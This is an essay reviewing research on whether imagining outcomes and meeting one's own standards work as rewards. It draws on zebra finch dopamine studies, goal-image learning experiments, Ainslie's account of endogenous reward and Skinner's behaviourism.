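An agent can also learn about an action without taking it or simulating any reward. *Beyond Experience* proposes a rule in which a real reward also changes the values of other actions, according to how closely the agent's world model links them to the one it took. If the agent believes that one of two rooms has plenty of food only when the other has little, finding unexpected food in the left room lowers the value of the right one. The rule fitted rodents' choices in a two-step task better than existing alternatives. When people or animals in an experiment change their minds about an untried option, researchers therefore have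 to rule out this kind of learning before attributing the change to imagination.

The woman's case would be easier to test. Suppose she wakes up keen to text and then ring, and a cousin tells her that her brother has lost his job and can't pay. If her keenness came from planning, it should disappear as soon as she believes the news. If imagining the call had reinforced it, she should still feel some urge to ring, even though she knows it will get her nothing.

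## Can meeting one's own standard work as a reward?

Suppose the woman rings her brother and he refuses to pay. She may still be pleased that she kept her temper, as she had promised herself. Her calm voice pleases her because it meets her standard, not because it is rewarding in itself, as sugar is. An actor rehearsing a quarrel would count the same voice as a failure. If meeting her standard works as a reward, she should be more likely to stay calm in her next difficult call, even though her brother refused to pay.

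Whether meeting one's own standard works as a reward is hard to test in adult humans, because other people have praised and scolded them since they were small. Songbirds are a simpler case. A young male zebra finch memorises the courtship song of an adult male, his tutor, and then practises until his own song resembles it. He receives no food for copying it well. *Correctness is its own reward* argues that a learner like this must somehow construct an internal reward function to guide the next attempt.

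### Mistakes the bird did not make

Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, made finches hear mistakes in their song that they had not made. A computer recognised a chosen syllable as the bird sang it and played a 50-millisecond sound over a little under half of the renditions, selected at random. For 10 of the 26 birds, the sound was a snippet from the wrong place in the bird's own song. For the rest, it was a synthetic sound resembling parts of the song.

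The researchers recorded 125 neurons in a midbrain region with many dopamine neurons, and 17 of them responded to the distortion. About 60 milliseconds after a distortion began, their firing fell by 75% on average. When the bird sang the syllable and no distortion came, their firing rose by 77% just after the distortion would have started. The researchers could trace 14 of the 125 neurons to Area X, a brain region that finches need to learn song, and 13 of those 14 responded this way.

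The rise is the more interesting result because an undistorted syllable is what the bird used to hear every time, so it can only be better than expected if the bird has come to expect distortions. To test this, the researchers gave ten birds two target syllables and distorted one much more often than the other. If an undistorted syllable counts as a reward of 1 and a distorted one as 0, the expected reward for each syllable is the proportion of its renditions that are undistorted, and the learning rule gives the prediction errors below.

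| | Syllable with 49% distortion | Syllable with 20% distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Prediction error after a clean rendition | +0.49 | +0.20 |
| Measured rise in firing | 67% | 22% |
| Prediction error after a distorted rendition | −0.51 | −0.80 |
| Measured fall in firing | 59% | 63% |

The rises fit the rule quite well. It predicts a response about 2.5 times as large for the first syllable, and the measured response was about 3 times as large. The falls fit badly, since the rarer distortion should have caused a clearly bigger drop but didn't. Gadagkar and colleagues note that dopamine neurons' responses to disappointments over food and juice also vary only weakly with the size of the disappointment. One likely reason is that a neuron's firing rate can't drop below zero, which leaves little room to signal how bad a result was.

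To test whether the birds simply disliked the snippets, the researchers played recordings of the bird's own song, with and without distortion, while the bird was silent. The same neurons responded similarly to both versions. So, at least for these neurons, the sound was not bad in itself and mattered only when it spoiled the bird's own singing.

*A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* (Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues, 2014) found a similar pattern in an area that receives information about sounds and sends signals to the dopamine region. Its neurons responded to disruptive sounds during singing but not during silence, and birds with damage to this area learned song poorly. This area may compare the song with the standard, or it may only relay signals along the pathway.

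A signal that looks like a prediction error counts as reinforcement only if it changes behaviour. Gadagkar and colleagues distorted a syllable in four birds' songs, on some days only when its pitch was low and on others only when it was high. The birds shifted their pitch away from the distorted versions, so the versions that sounded right became more frequent. This meets the definition of reinforcement. A computer controlled which versions were distorted, but they sounded wrong only by the bird's own standard.

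It is less clear which standard the neurons were using. The bird whose pitch the researchers plotted was about four months old, when a finch has normally settled on its song. By then, the bird's usual song is much like his tutor's, and a distorted syllable matches neither. The neurons might have been comparing each syllable with his usual song rather than with a model he was trying to copy.

### Practice without an audience

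Two studies in *Nature* in March 2025 are useful here because they followed young birds whose songs were still changing. In one, Gadagkar and colleagues recorded dopamine while tracking the song's development, according to the University of Washington's *Fairhall lab and Columbia University researchers join forces on groundbreaking study*. The Simons Foundation's *Singing Finches Tell Us How Dopamine Levels Guide Adolescent Learning* (2025) reports that dopamine rose during successful attempts and fell during unsuccessful ones. The researchers later found that they had mistakenly clipped 15.9% of their audio data. Their *Author Correction* reports that the conclusions did not change when they repeated the analyses with the original recordings.

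Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice* (2025) describes the other study, in which a Duke University team put young male birds alone in soundproof rooms to practise as they liked. No female or tutor was there to reward a good attempt, but dopamine in the birds' song circuit still tracked how good each rendition was. Acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, also raised dopamine during singing. The birds needed both chemicals to learn, but only dopamine tracked the quality of the song.

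These recordings show that dopamine is correlated with good singing, but not that it improves singing. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* comes closer to testing whether it does. The experimenters made Bengalese finches hear errors in their own song, which finches normally correct, and found that depleting the birds' dopamine disrupted this correction. However, dopamine may also affect how much effort a bird makes and which correction it chooses, so the birds may have lost more than a reward.

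In a recent preprint, *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) found bursts of dopamine as birds began a sequence of song. During learning, these bursts had moved from later in the sequence towards its start. The full learning rule predicts this kind of shift when an early event comes to signal a later reward. When the researchers suppressed dopamine signalling at the start of sequences in adults, the song gradually and severely deteriorated. But a burst at the start can't be a grade for notes the bird has not sung yet. It may reflect what the bird expects, or help start the sequence.

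Even so, the finch is the best example so far of an agent that shapes its own behaviour. Unlike a person rehearsing in imagination, he produces real sounds, which vary, and he can strengthen those that come closer to the model. He can't learn from a rise in dopamine whether a note was too high or too low, but he can find the right pitch by varying it and keeping the versions that raise dopamine. He ends up with a song he could not sing when he began, which is more novel than a choice between two names.

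### An image that matters once

A finch takes time to acquire his standard and then keeps it, whereas people can adopt one in seconds and drop it again. *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such a short-lived standard can support learning from reward.

In an ordinary learning task, people choose between options and receive points for good choices. Points are secondary reinforcers that people already know from games and exams. McDougle and colleagues replaced them with abstract images. Before each choice, the participant learned which image was the goal for that trial. She had never seen this image before. If it appeared after her choice, she had succeeded. The goal image changed on every trial.

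Each image was a goal only once, so no image could build up a history of reward, but the choices were repeated and their values could change. The reward function in this task is a rule such as "1 if the outcome matches the image I have in mind, 0 if not". A match can therefore raise the value of a choice exactly as a point would.

People learned from the images in a similar way to how they learned from points, and brain scans showed similar responses to success in regions that process rewards. People who did better on a separate test of executive function, the ability to hold and apply rules, learned better from goal images. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, which supports executive function, was more closely correlated with activity in reward regions during this kind of learning. On this link, the published version, *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, says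 only that prefrontal control "may play a role".

This result may have a simpler explanation, which also applied to the experiment with imagined acquaintances. The goal image shows the participant that she chose correctly, and she may just remember which choice was correct. The response in reward regions suggests that success was also rewarding, but people may find it rewarding to get things right, however they find out. The image would then be just another way of marking a choice as correct, and people have been praised for correct answers since primary school.

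### When there are too many goals

If people must keep a goal in mind to notice that they have reached it, learning should suffer when there is more to keep in mind. Molinaro and Collins (2025) tested this in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* by varying how many images could be goals. In an earlier version of the task, people learned which of three actions went with each of six pictures, from either points or goal images. People learned less accurately as the number of possible goals rose.

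Molinaro and Collins explain this by competition for working memory, the small store that holds information for immediate use. People who use it to hold goals have less of it left for the task itself. With consistent experience, they can replace the list of goals with a "compressed" reward function, a simple rule based on what the goals have in common. If every goal image contained a red circle, for example, they could forget the individual images and look for red circles. They can move this rule to long-term memory, which frees working memory and makes learning more efficient.

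So people learn less from goals that are hard to remember, but this does not show that reaching them is less rewarding. A participant who has forgotten the goal image gets no signal from success because she doesn't know she has succeeded. The woman faces the same problem on a smaller scale. She can apply the rule "stay calm" in the middle of a call, but if she had promised to avoid ten particular remarks about money, she might keep or break that promise without noticing.

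Goals also change which options look valuable. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, asked people sometimes to pick the best of several options and sometimes the worst. In most earlier experiments people had only picked the best, so brain activity could have reflected either how rewarding an option was or how well it fitted the task. When these differed, fit with the task had the dominant effect on both choices and brain activity, although separate signals for expected reward remained.

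This makes it less surprising that an abstract image can stand in for a reward. But people who pick the worst item on a menu because an experimenter asked them to are presumably no more likely to order it later. A goal can control what people do now without strengthening any later behaviour. McDougle's experiment is more relevant because it measured learning.

### Inventing a game

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the goal. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) let people make up their own. They built a simulation of a child's bedroom with balls, blocks, furniture and other objects, and asked online participants to propose a single-player game that could be scored. They collected 98 games, such as throwing a ball so that it bounces off the wall into the bin.

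The researchers then translated each game by hand into a short program. One part of the program describes what counts as playing, for instance throwing a ball that comes to rest in the bin. Another part scores what happened. The program can also specify how to arrange the room and when the game ends. Running the program on a record of someone's actions produces a reward, so the goal is a reward function.

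Suppose a player has five balls and gets a point for each one that lands in the bin. A beginner who expects to score 2 and scores 3 has a prediction error of +1, while a better player who expects 4 and scores 3 has an error of −1. The beginner is pleased and the better player is disappointed, even though they have the same standard and the same score. A standard can therefore keep producing a learning signal as someone improves, but only while her results differ from what she expects.

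Writing goals as programs also shows how people can have so many goals. Participants made most of their games by recombining a small stock of parts. The five most common structures, out of 126, made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while half of the structures appeared only once. Participants also used common sense when combining parts. They threw balls and stacked blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls.

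Davidson and colleagues used this to build a program that invents games. It first learned to tell human games from versions the researchers had randomly damaged. It then repeatedly altered and recombined games, keeping a varied set of those that scored well. Human judges could not tell its games from human ones when the two were of a similar type. Judges rated its more unusual games lower on average, and some were incoherent, such as one that combined throwing a golf ball with placing blocks for no obvious reason.

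A program that outputs a score does not explain why anyone would care about the score. A spectator can count the balls in the bin as accurately as the player and feel nothing. Davidson and colleagues asked people how human-like and how fun the games seemed, but did not test whether scoring a point made people throw the same way again. Their work describes what a self-set standard might consist of and leaves open whether meeting it reinforces behaviour.

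### Where does the standard get its force?

In *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), Juechems and Summerfield propose that animals keep track of the state they are in and the state they want, along several dimensions at once, and try to reduce the distance between them. In a simple version:

reward = distance from the goal before − distance from the goal after

A runner who wants to manage 5 km, and whose best so far is 3, starts at a distance of 2 from her goal. If she runs 4 km, the distance falls to 1, so her reward is 1. The same run earns nothing for a runner with the same best who only wanted to manage 3. The formula also fits hunger, since food brings a hungry animal closer to the state it wants and does little for a full one. But the formula takes the goal as given. Evolution can explain why a body aims for a certain level of blood sugar, but it does not obviously explain why Gareth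 Wild, an example from Davidson and colleagues, set himself the goal of parking in every space in a supermarket car park.

Rigoli (2026) makes much the same complaint in *On the origin of the reward function*. He counts Juechems and Summerfield among the theorists who typically assume that evolution has made certain things rewarding, and asks how people learn to want other things. He distinguishes ends, which people value for their own sake, from means, such as a fridge that holds chocolate. To show that the reward function itself can change, he needs an example of something that was neutral at first, became attractive through learning, and stayed attractive when it no longer led to anything good.

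Rigoli's main evidence is a 2005 experiment with rats by Parkinson and colleagues. The rats first learned that a cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave them sugar water together with a chemical that made them sick. After that, the rats could press a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water. If they wanted the cue only as a means to the sugar, they should have stopped pressing. They kept pressing, and Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself.

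That conclusion seems too strong. Under the learning rule, the cue would have a stored value, which would not change after the sugar was made unpleasant until the rat met the cue and the bad sugar together. The agent that still sets off for the next room after hearing that the food has gone behaves the same way. The rats may therefore have been acting on an outdated value, not seeking the cue for its own sake. Still, the experiment shows that something can keep working as a reward after the reward that gave it value has lost its own, and a person's standard could do the same.

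Rigoli's other route is imitation, in which someone adopts the incentives that another person pursues. He calls this imitative incentive learning, and suggests that it evolved because it lets people make full use of what others know and because people who want the same things can cooperate more easily. The children in Bandura and Kupers's bowling game demanded more of themselves after watching a demanding player, as this theory would predict. But they may only have learned when it was proper to take a sweet, without coming to want a high score.

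Xiang and Gershman instead explain the drive to improve through planning, without adding a reward for improvement. On this view, people practise because they expect the skill to bring later rewards. Suppose a player values a win at 5 and the effort of an hour's practice at −1, and the practice raises her chance of winning each game from 30% to 40%. Over four games, it adds an expected 4 × 0.1 × 5 = 2, which outweighs the effort. With one game left, it adds only 0.5, so she should not practise.

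Planning for later rewards explains a good deal of practice with fewer assumptions. One test is whether people lose interest in improving a skill when they learn that they will never use it again. Someone who still works at the hard bars of a piano piece she will never play again may be getting something from the improvement itself, though she could also be planning to use the technique in other pieces. The account fits finches poorly. A good song may help a male find a mate, but nothing suggests that a young bird works this out, and his dopamine responds as he sings. Planning also needs rewards to plan for, and the account leaves unexplained where those come from.

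### Whose standard is it?

Someone who picks her own goal may still care about it because of other people. Davidson's participants could decide what would score, but the researchers had asked them to come up with a game. McDougle's participants did not choose their images. Rigoli notes in a footnote about laboratory tasks that a person who follows an instruction may place no value on succeeding at it, and may want only to feel capable, avoid boredom, comply or win the experimenter's admiration. If she wants to comply or be admired, the experimenter is the source of the reward. Hayes and colleagues found that goals helped students to study only when other people knew about them, which suggests that this is a serious possibility.

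A better experiment would let people choose their own goal images in private, with their pay fixed in advance and a credible promise that nobody would see the results. If they learned as well as people whom the experimenter watched, a wish to comply or be admired could not explain much of their learning, but a wish to feel capable still could. Rigoli thinks there is good evidence for at least two inborn motives beyond bodily needs, sociability and curiosity, and mentions competence as a popular third candidate. If the desire for competence is also inborn, people may not need a history of praise to enjoy meeting a standard, though past praise could determine which standards they adopt.

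A standard learned from others doesn't have to get its force from external reinforcement. The finch takes his standard from a tutor, and his readiness to be rewarded by matching it presumably evolved, but nobody has to reward him for singing well. A child could likewise copy a parent's standard of politeness. She could also adopt it because the parent praised her for being polite, and in an ordinary family both will have happened.

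Meeting one's own standard can probably work as a reward. The evidence is strong for finches, where the reward depends on a comparison the bird himself makes. In people, a new goal can produce a learning signal within a single trial, without any earlier reward for that outcome. It is much less certain that the goal would have any effect without instructions, pay or years of praise for getting things right. If the woman learned as a child that shouting meant losing dessert, her pride in a calm call may still come from that, but it could also make her calmer on the next one.

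She can also decide that shouting once doesn't count, whereas the finch presumably can't decide that a squawk was close enough to his tutor's song.

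## Why do people not simply reward themselves without limit?

If the woman can decide that shouting once doesn't count, she could presumably also decide that doing nothing counts, and feel pleased with herself all day without ringing anyone. Few people manage this. Scott Alexander's blog post *Can You Condition Yourself?* (2013) argues that feelings a person can produce at will are unlikely to reinforce behaviour much, because evolution would have eliminated brains that worked that way.

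He imagines a caveman who meets a sabre-toothed tiger and can choose to feel either fear, which is unpleasant, or happiness, which is pleasant. If chosen feelings worked as rewards and punishments, the caveman would learn to feel happy around tigers instead of afraid, and a tiger would soon kill him. The same reasoning applies to hunger, cold and illness. Reward is useful to an animal because it depends on things the animal can't change just by wishing. If an animal could reward itself by changing its feelings, that would nearly always be easier than finding food.

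### The dinner table and the victory gesture

A friend's self-help class taught people to pump a fist, shout, picture their success and try to feel good whenever they did something they wanted to do more often. Alexander tried this "victory gesture" and felt no urge to repeat it, which he took as a sign that it was a weak reward. He also argued that a chocolate bar left in the fridge for a week is unlikely to motivate its owner to do his homework, since it hasn't even motivated him to go to the fridge.

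His other example is dinner. For decades, he had sat down at a table, picked up his cutlery and almost immediately tasted food he liked. But when he was going to eat out later, he had no desire to sit at the empty table and wave his knife and fork about. He tried this too and didn't enjoy it. He concluded that an action does not become attractive just because reward has reliably followed it.

A commenter called Divia made the good point in reply that animals learn when an action will be rewarded, as well as which action. A pigeon that gets food for pecking only while a light is on will stop pecking when the light goes off, which doesn't show that food failed to reinforce pecking. Planning to eat could be a signal like the light. Another commenter, Roman Davis, said that when he was hungry he did sometimes feel an urge to chew or walk into the kitchen, even if he wasn't planning to eat.

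Divia also objected that consequences train behaviour, not emotions. The tiger triggers fear, the fear makes the caveman run, and getting away strengthens running. But thinking happy thoughts is also a behaviour, and Divia said she used such thoughts to reinforce plugging in her phone. If they can reinforce other behaviour, it is unclear why they don't also reinforce thinking happy thoughts.

A simpler weakness of the tiger argument is that it rules out only chosen feelings strong enough to drown out fear. A caveman who cheers himself up slightly but is still terrified will run. The commenter gwern pointed out that masturbation is common among animals, so evolution has clearly not eliminated all self-given reward. Alexander answered that masturbation is not purely mental, and that people find it tempting, whereas nobody is addicted to victory gestures. The second point is stronger, because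 a self-given reward powerful enough to train someone should also be powerful enough to crave.

One commenter, Malcolm, pumped his fist whenever he noticed himself picking his nose or about to, and reported that he almost lost the habit within a day. If the gesture had simply reinforced whatever came before it, the fist pumps that followed picking should have made him pick his nose more. He thought he had rewarded himself for noticing, but paying attention to a habit can reduce it without any reward.

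### Rewards that a person expects

Alexander compared self-conditioning to tickling yourself, which fails because you expect it. We can make this more precise with the learning rule. Suppose the woman knows that a fist pump gives her pleasure worth 0.2, and decides to do one after ringing her brother. When she does it, she expects 0.2 and gets 0.2, so the prediction error is zero.

That isn't quite enough, because under the full rule an action can gain value from what it leads to. But the fist pump, like the cake, is available whether or not she rings, so it adds as much value to not ringing as to ringing.

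The evidence for the first step is good. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, most dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more for one or two tenths of a second when a reward is better than predicted, and less when it is worse. When the reward matches the prediction, their firing doesn't change.

But a zero error only stops further learning. A rat that gets food for every press comes to expect the food, and it keeps pressing. So expectation can explain why self-reward doesn't grow without limit, but not why someone who enjoys a daydream ever stops. Expectation may also explain why self-help techniques seem to work at first. If the woman had expected nothing from her first fist pump, the error would have been 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.2, it would fall to about 0.03 by the tenth.

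Animals behave differently when something produces the dopamine signal directly. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) let mice press a lever to switch on their own dopamine neurons with a laser. The mice learned to press without any food, and they did not slow down as mice pressing for food do once they are full. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes a similar experiment in which some mice kept pressing even when they also got a foot shock. Presumably the laser makes the neurons fire whether or not the mouse expects it. Even so, Rossi's mice changed how fast they pressed when each stimulation required a different number of presses, which suggests that they were regulating how much stimulation they got.

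People can activate the same region by imagining rewards, at least a little. In the experiment in *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation*, participants in a scanner imagined good food, achievements, friends or romance while a smiley face rose and fell with activity in their dopamine midbrain. The researchers had already found that imagining rewards activates this region. *Co-Boost*, a plan for a trial with cocaine users, reports that users in an earlier pilot learned to raise this activity about as well as healthy people, but that the effect did not transfer after a single session. The rising smiley is also a small external reward, so this is weak evidence that people can activate the region unaided.

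An imagined event can still surprise the person imagining it if she doesn't fully control how it turns out. *Social drives 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of someone who hears a confusing remark from an important person and realises an hour later that it was a compliment. The reward comes at that moment, from thinking alone. The woman's discovery that a text message would put her brother in a better mood is similar. She can also be surprised by how appealing an imagined meal is, if she is hungrier than she had realised.

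### Running out of appetite

Ainslie (2013), a psychiatrist, thinks that people can produce a great deal of reward by imagination, but that they soon run out of appetite for this "endogenous reward".

His main example is solitaire. Nothing outside the game depends on the result, yet a player who takes an interest comes to care how the cards fall. She could win immediately by cheating, but winning would soon stop being exciting. She also can't make herself care on demand and has to build up her interest gradually. If a billionaire offered her a million dollars to find the next card extremely important, and checked her physical reactions, she could not do it.

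What stops her from saving up her appetite for the best moment is impatience. Ainslie's theory relies on experiments suggesting that people and animals discount delayed rewards along a hyperbolic curve, which in its usual form is:

value now = size of reward ÷ (1 + impatience × delay)

Suppose the woman can skip to the happy ending of a daydream for a pleasure of 2 now, or let the story develop for a pleasure of 5 in two minutes. If her impatience is 1 per minute, the later pleasure is worth 5 ÷ (1 + 2) to her now, or about 1.7, so she skips ahead. Ten minutes earlier she would have preferred to let the story develop, because skipping ahead was then worth 2 ÷ 11 (0.18) and waiting was worth 5 ÷ 13 (0.38). Her preference would never reverse if each minute of delay reduced a pleasure's value by the same proportion, as in the learning rule. She can guard against a similar change of mind about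 biscuits by keeping them out of reach, but it is much harder to stop herself thinking ahead in a daydream.

According to Ainslie, people therefore learn to tie endogenous reward to rare or surprising events that they can't bring about at will. Baseball fans care more about a real game than a simulated one, and more about a play-off game than an ordinary one. A commenter on Alexander's post suggested that a fist pump may add to the pleasure of a real achievement but be pointless otherwise. Ainslie's theory predicts this, and also predicts that the gesture would lose its effect if the woman used it every time she opened an envelope.

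Ainslie distinguishes two ways a pleasure wears out. A player who is tired of solitaire may enjoy it again after a rest, but a joke never regains the effect it had the first time. Expectation explains the joke quite well, but it explains the solitaire less easily, because the player still knows how the game goes. So if the woman's daydream about an apology becomes enjoyable again after a week without it, that is evidence for the appetite explanation, unless she has forgotten how it felt.

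There is little direct evidence for this theory. Ainslie cites an experiment in which people enjoyed an unexplained gift more than one that was explained immediately. In another, by Hsee and colleagues, students could hand in paperwork nearby or at a place 15 minutes' walk away, and got a chocolate either way. Most walked only if the distant place offered a different kind of chocolate, although students valued the two kinds equally. Those who walked reported being happier. Ainslie thinks the different chocolate gave them a pretext for treating the walk as important, but people who choose to walk may be more cheerful to begin with, or may enjoy walking. A better test would let people imagine something pleasant as often as they liked and measure how quickly it stopped being rewarding. Ainslie admits that his account is much less precise than existing models of external reward.

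### What a person can believe

A person who wants to enjoy an imagined event may also fail to believe in it. Byrnes, who works on AI safety and theories of the brain, has proposed that the brain discards predictions that experience contradicts, so someone who has heard a door handle click every time can't help expecting the click. A hungry man can tell himself that food has magically appeared in his cupboard, but he knows he is fooling himself and has learned that this ends in disappointment. If the thought of food is worth 1 and the thought of fooling himself is worth −1, the fantasy has a total value of 0.

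Byrnes similarly thinks that people unlearn desires that stop predicting reward. This makes it puzzling that people still fear a spider they can't see. Evolution could build a brain that reacts to the sight of a big spider, but not one with a built-in detector for "there is a spider somewhere behind the sofa", because that situation has no fixed appearance. If only the sight of the spider produced a bad signal, people could feel better by closing their eyes, and would gradually learn that spiders out of sight are harmless.

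Byrnes's solution is that part of the brain learns to predict the built-in reaction and can then trigger it. Believing that a spider is nearby has a lot in common with seeing one, so the belief keeps producing a real negative signal. This also gives a different answer to the tiger argument. The caveman can't learn to be happy about the tiger because the negative signal continues as long as he believes it is there.

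However, the same mechanism makes self-reward look easier. An imagined apology is a lot like a real one, so it should produce some of the same signal, and only the woman's knowledge that the apology hasn't happened would limit that signal. Byrnes supports his theory with everyday examples and a hypothesis about brain circuits, but the theory still needs an experimental test. An experiment could vary how strongly people believe that an imagined event will happen, keep its vividness constant, and measure how much imagining it changes their later choices.

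Even if belief limits imagination, people can choose what to think about. Byrnes points out that if a friend's suffering is unpleasant to see, that is a reason to help him, but also to look away or decide that he is fine. The woman can avoid looking at her bank statement even though she can't convince herself that her brother has paid her back. Byrnes thinks that anxiety partly prevents this by drawing people's attention back to what they would rather ignore.

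### Telling imagined events from real ones

*Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) argues that people risk confusing imagination with reality because the brain uses its perceptual system for imagination as well. Someone who mistook an imagined tiger for a real one, for example, would run away for no reason. A separate system would prevent this confusion, but it would have to duplicate everything the brain has learned from perception. Sharing one system lets people work out how tea-flavoured jelly would taste, as long as they can tell that they have only imagined eating it.

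*Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (Dijkstra and Fleming, 2023) studied how people avoid confusing imagination with reality. About 270 people imagined a striped pattern while looking at flickering noise on a screen. On the last trial, without warning, a real pattern gradually appeared until it was just about visible. Each person had only one trial with a real pattern, because people who know that real patterns may appear start looking for them. When the real stripes matched the imagined ones, 41% of people judged that they had seen something real, compared with 25% when the real stripes were at right angles to the imagined ones.

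The result suggests that the brain adds imagined and real signals together, and that people take the total as real if it is strong enough. If the threshold is 1, an imagined pattern with a strength of 0.6 and a faint real one with a strength of 0.5 would each fall short alone, but together they would pass. In a second experiment, no pattern appeared, and the people who wrongly thought they had seen one had just rated their imagery as more vivid than the others did.

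This contradicts a 1910 experiment in which Mary Cheves West Perky secretly projected faint pictures onto a wall and people mistook them for their own imagination. Matching stripes seemed more real, but they should have seemed less real if people discounted any signal that matched what they meant to imagine.

Brain scans fit the idea of a threshold. *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (Dijkstra et al., 2025) found that activity in the fusiform gyrus, part of the visual system, reflected the combined strength of imagery and perception, and predicted the trials on which people confused the two. Another region, the anterior insula, seems to determine whether the signal is strong enough to count as real, according to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*. The researchers have not yet tested whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus makes images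 seem more real.

Strength can't be the only clue to whether something is real. *Imagery*, a 2026 paper, notes that people can vividly imagine impossible objects, and can often move an image around as they like, which they can't do with real things. But Dijkstra and colleagues point out that some images come to mind involuntarily, so a lack of control doesn't prove that something is real. The brain may have better information than people use. *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026) discusses recordings in which seeing and imagining shared about 40% of neurons, yet a computer program could tell the two apart from only a few cells. People don't seem to notice their mistakes by feeling unsure, either, if *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) is right.

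The ability to tell imagination from reality probably protects people from false beliefs more than from imagined rewards. Someone watching a film knows the characters don't exist, but may cry anyway. The participants who learned to prefer certain acquaintances also knew they were only imagining the pleasant events. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* proposes that separating reality from imagination plays an important part in learning, but the experiments with striped patterns measured only what people judged to be real, so they don't show whether an image has less effect on later choices once the person recognises it as imaginary.

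### Where the limits fail

Hallucinations are the clearest failures to tell imagination from reality. About 40% of people with Parkinson's disease have visual hallucinations. Scientific American quotes Dijkstra as suggesting that hallucinations in schizophrenia may come from a badly set threshold for judging an image real. If so, an ordinary mental image could seem real without being unusually vivid.

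Daydreaming is a milder and more common case. Roman Davis commented on Alexander's post that he daydreamed about success all the time, but that using the feeling to get anything done sounded impossible. This makes sense if a pleasant image reinforces only the imagining. Belief also only weakly limits daydreams about the distant future, because a prediction of being famous in twenty years won't be tested for a long time. Ainslie notes that people even savour holidays they know they will never have time to take.

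Fantasies can also include their own rare events. Ainslie describes J. Henry Waugh, a lonely accountant in a novel by Robert Coover, who spends his life running an imaginary baseball league with dice. Waugh can't simply award himself victories, because the dice determine the results. When a rare throw kills his favourite player, the urge to cheat becomes a crisis that overwhelms his life. He has solved the problem of appetite by tying his rewards to events he doesn't control, but as a result he cares about almost nothing else.

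Ainslie suggests that people keep imagining things that make them miserable because an unpleasant thought briefly rewards attention before it hurts. Suppose turning to a worry is worth 1 immediately and −3 four seconds later. If a person's impatience is 1 per second, the later pain counts for only 3 ÷ (1 + 1 × 4), or 0.6, when she chooses. The worry then has a net value of 0.4, so she turns to it and ends up worse off by 2. Ainslie adds that phobias, intrusive memories and fears about illness fade much less with repetition than pleasures do.

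This account of worry is speculative, and Ainslie accepts that other models are possible. Imagined fears can also fade, as they did in the phobic patients treated with imagery. The spider example suggests a simpler explanation. If believing in a danger keeps producing a bad signal, the fear should last as long as the belief. This may have survived natural selection because a needless fright usually harms an animal less than failing to notice a tiger.

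Fear can also keep the woman from correcting her belief, because if she avoids her brother after imagining him shouting at her, he has no chance to prove her wrong. According to *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, people judge whether a remembered event really happened partly by how much sensory detail it has and how much mental work went into producing it. If she has pictured the argument vividly, many times and without trying, it could come to resemble a real memory, and she might become sure that her brother had once shouted at her about the money.

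## Does the evidence refute behaviourism?

A behaviourist could accept that the woman avoids her brother because she has imagined him shouting at her. He would then ask why she imagined it and expect to find the answer in her past, perhaps in real quarrels with her brother or father. Whether research on imagination, planning and personal standards refutes him depends on which of three claims he defends.

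The boldest behaviourist claim is that the causes of behaviour lie outside the organism. A more modest claim, which Skinner also held, is that thoughts are private events that obey the same laws as public behaviour. In *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away*, Dennett (1974), who was not a behaviourist, defends a third claim, that anything that learns must rely on some version of the law of effect, but that the selection can take place among candidates inside the head.

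People can hold one of these claims without the others. John Watson, an earlier behaviourist, wanted psychology to leave out mental states because scientists can't observe them publicly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Skinner included them, and according to *Do We Need the Environment to Explain Operant Behavior?*, he thought the heart of his position was its answer to what is inside the skin and how we know about it.

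### How Skinner explained self-reward

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), his book on language, Skinner relied heavily on automatic reinforcement, in which a response produces its own reward. A child imitates the sound of an aeroplane and enjoys the likeness. A musician plays what he finds reinforcing to hear. Someone who repeats a word correctly can hear that he got it right, and this strengthens the response.

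The idea is less mysterious than it sounds, since most actions affect the person who performs them. In *Why Private Events Are Associative*, Epstein (2009) links behaviour and thought through the observation that "every response is also a stimulus". If the woman mutters "stay calm", she hears the words, and they may affect what she does next. A behaviourist can argue that saying them silently works in a similar way.

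Skinner also appealed to rules, which he thought people derive from contingencies. A rule such as "ask politely" sums up which requests have worked. A behaviourist can add that people follow rules, including those they give themselves, because doing as they were told has usually been rewarded. On this account, the woman's promise to keep her temper works like an instruction from a parent, except that she gives it herself.

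Her pleasure in keeping the promise may come from her history. Skinner regarded approval and money as secondary reinforcers. If her parents approved whenever she stayed calm, her own calm voice could have become rewarding, and it might stay rewarding long after they stopped listening.

All of this could be true. Rats kept working for a cue after the sugar paired with it had become disgusting to them, which suggests that such a reward can outlast its source. But Skinner usually proposed a history without knowing anything about the person's actual past. Dennett (1981), in *Brainstorms*, complains that Skinner was in effect saying that one of many possible series of events had happened, without knowing which. These possible histories have only one thing in common, which is that each would have taught the person the same information. Dennett concludes that Skinner relied on stored information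 as much as any cognitive psychologist, but described it more clumsily.

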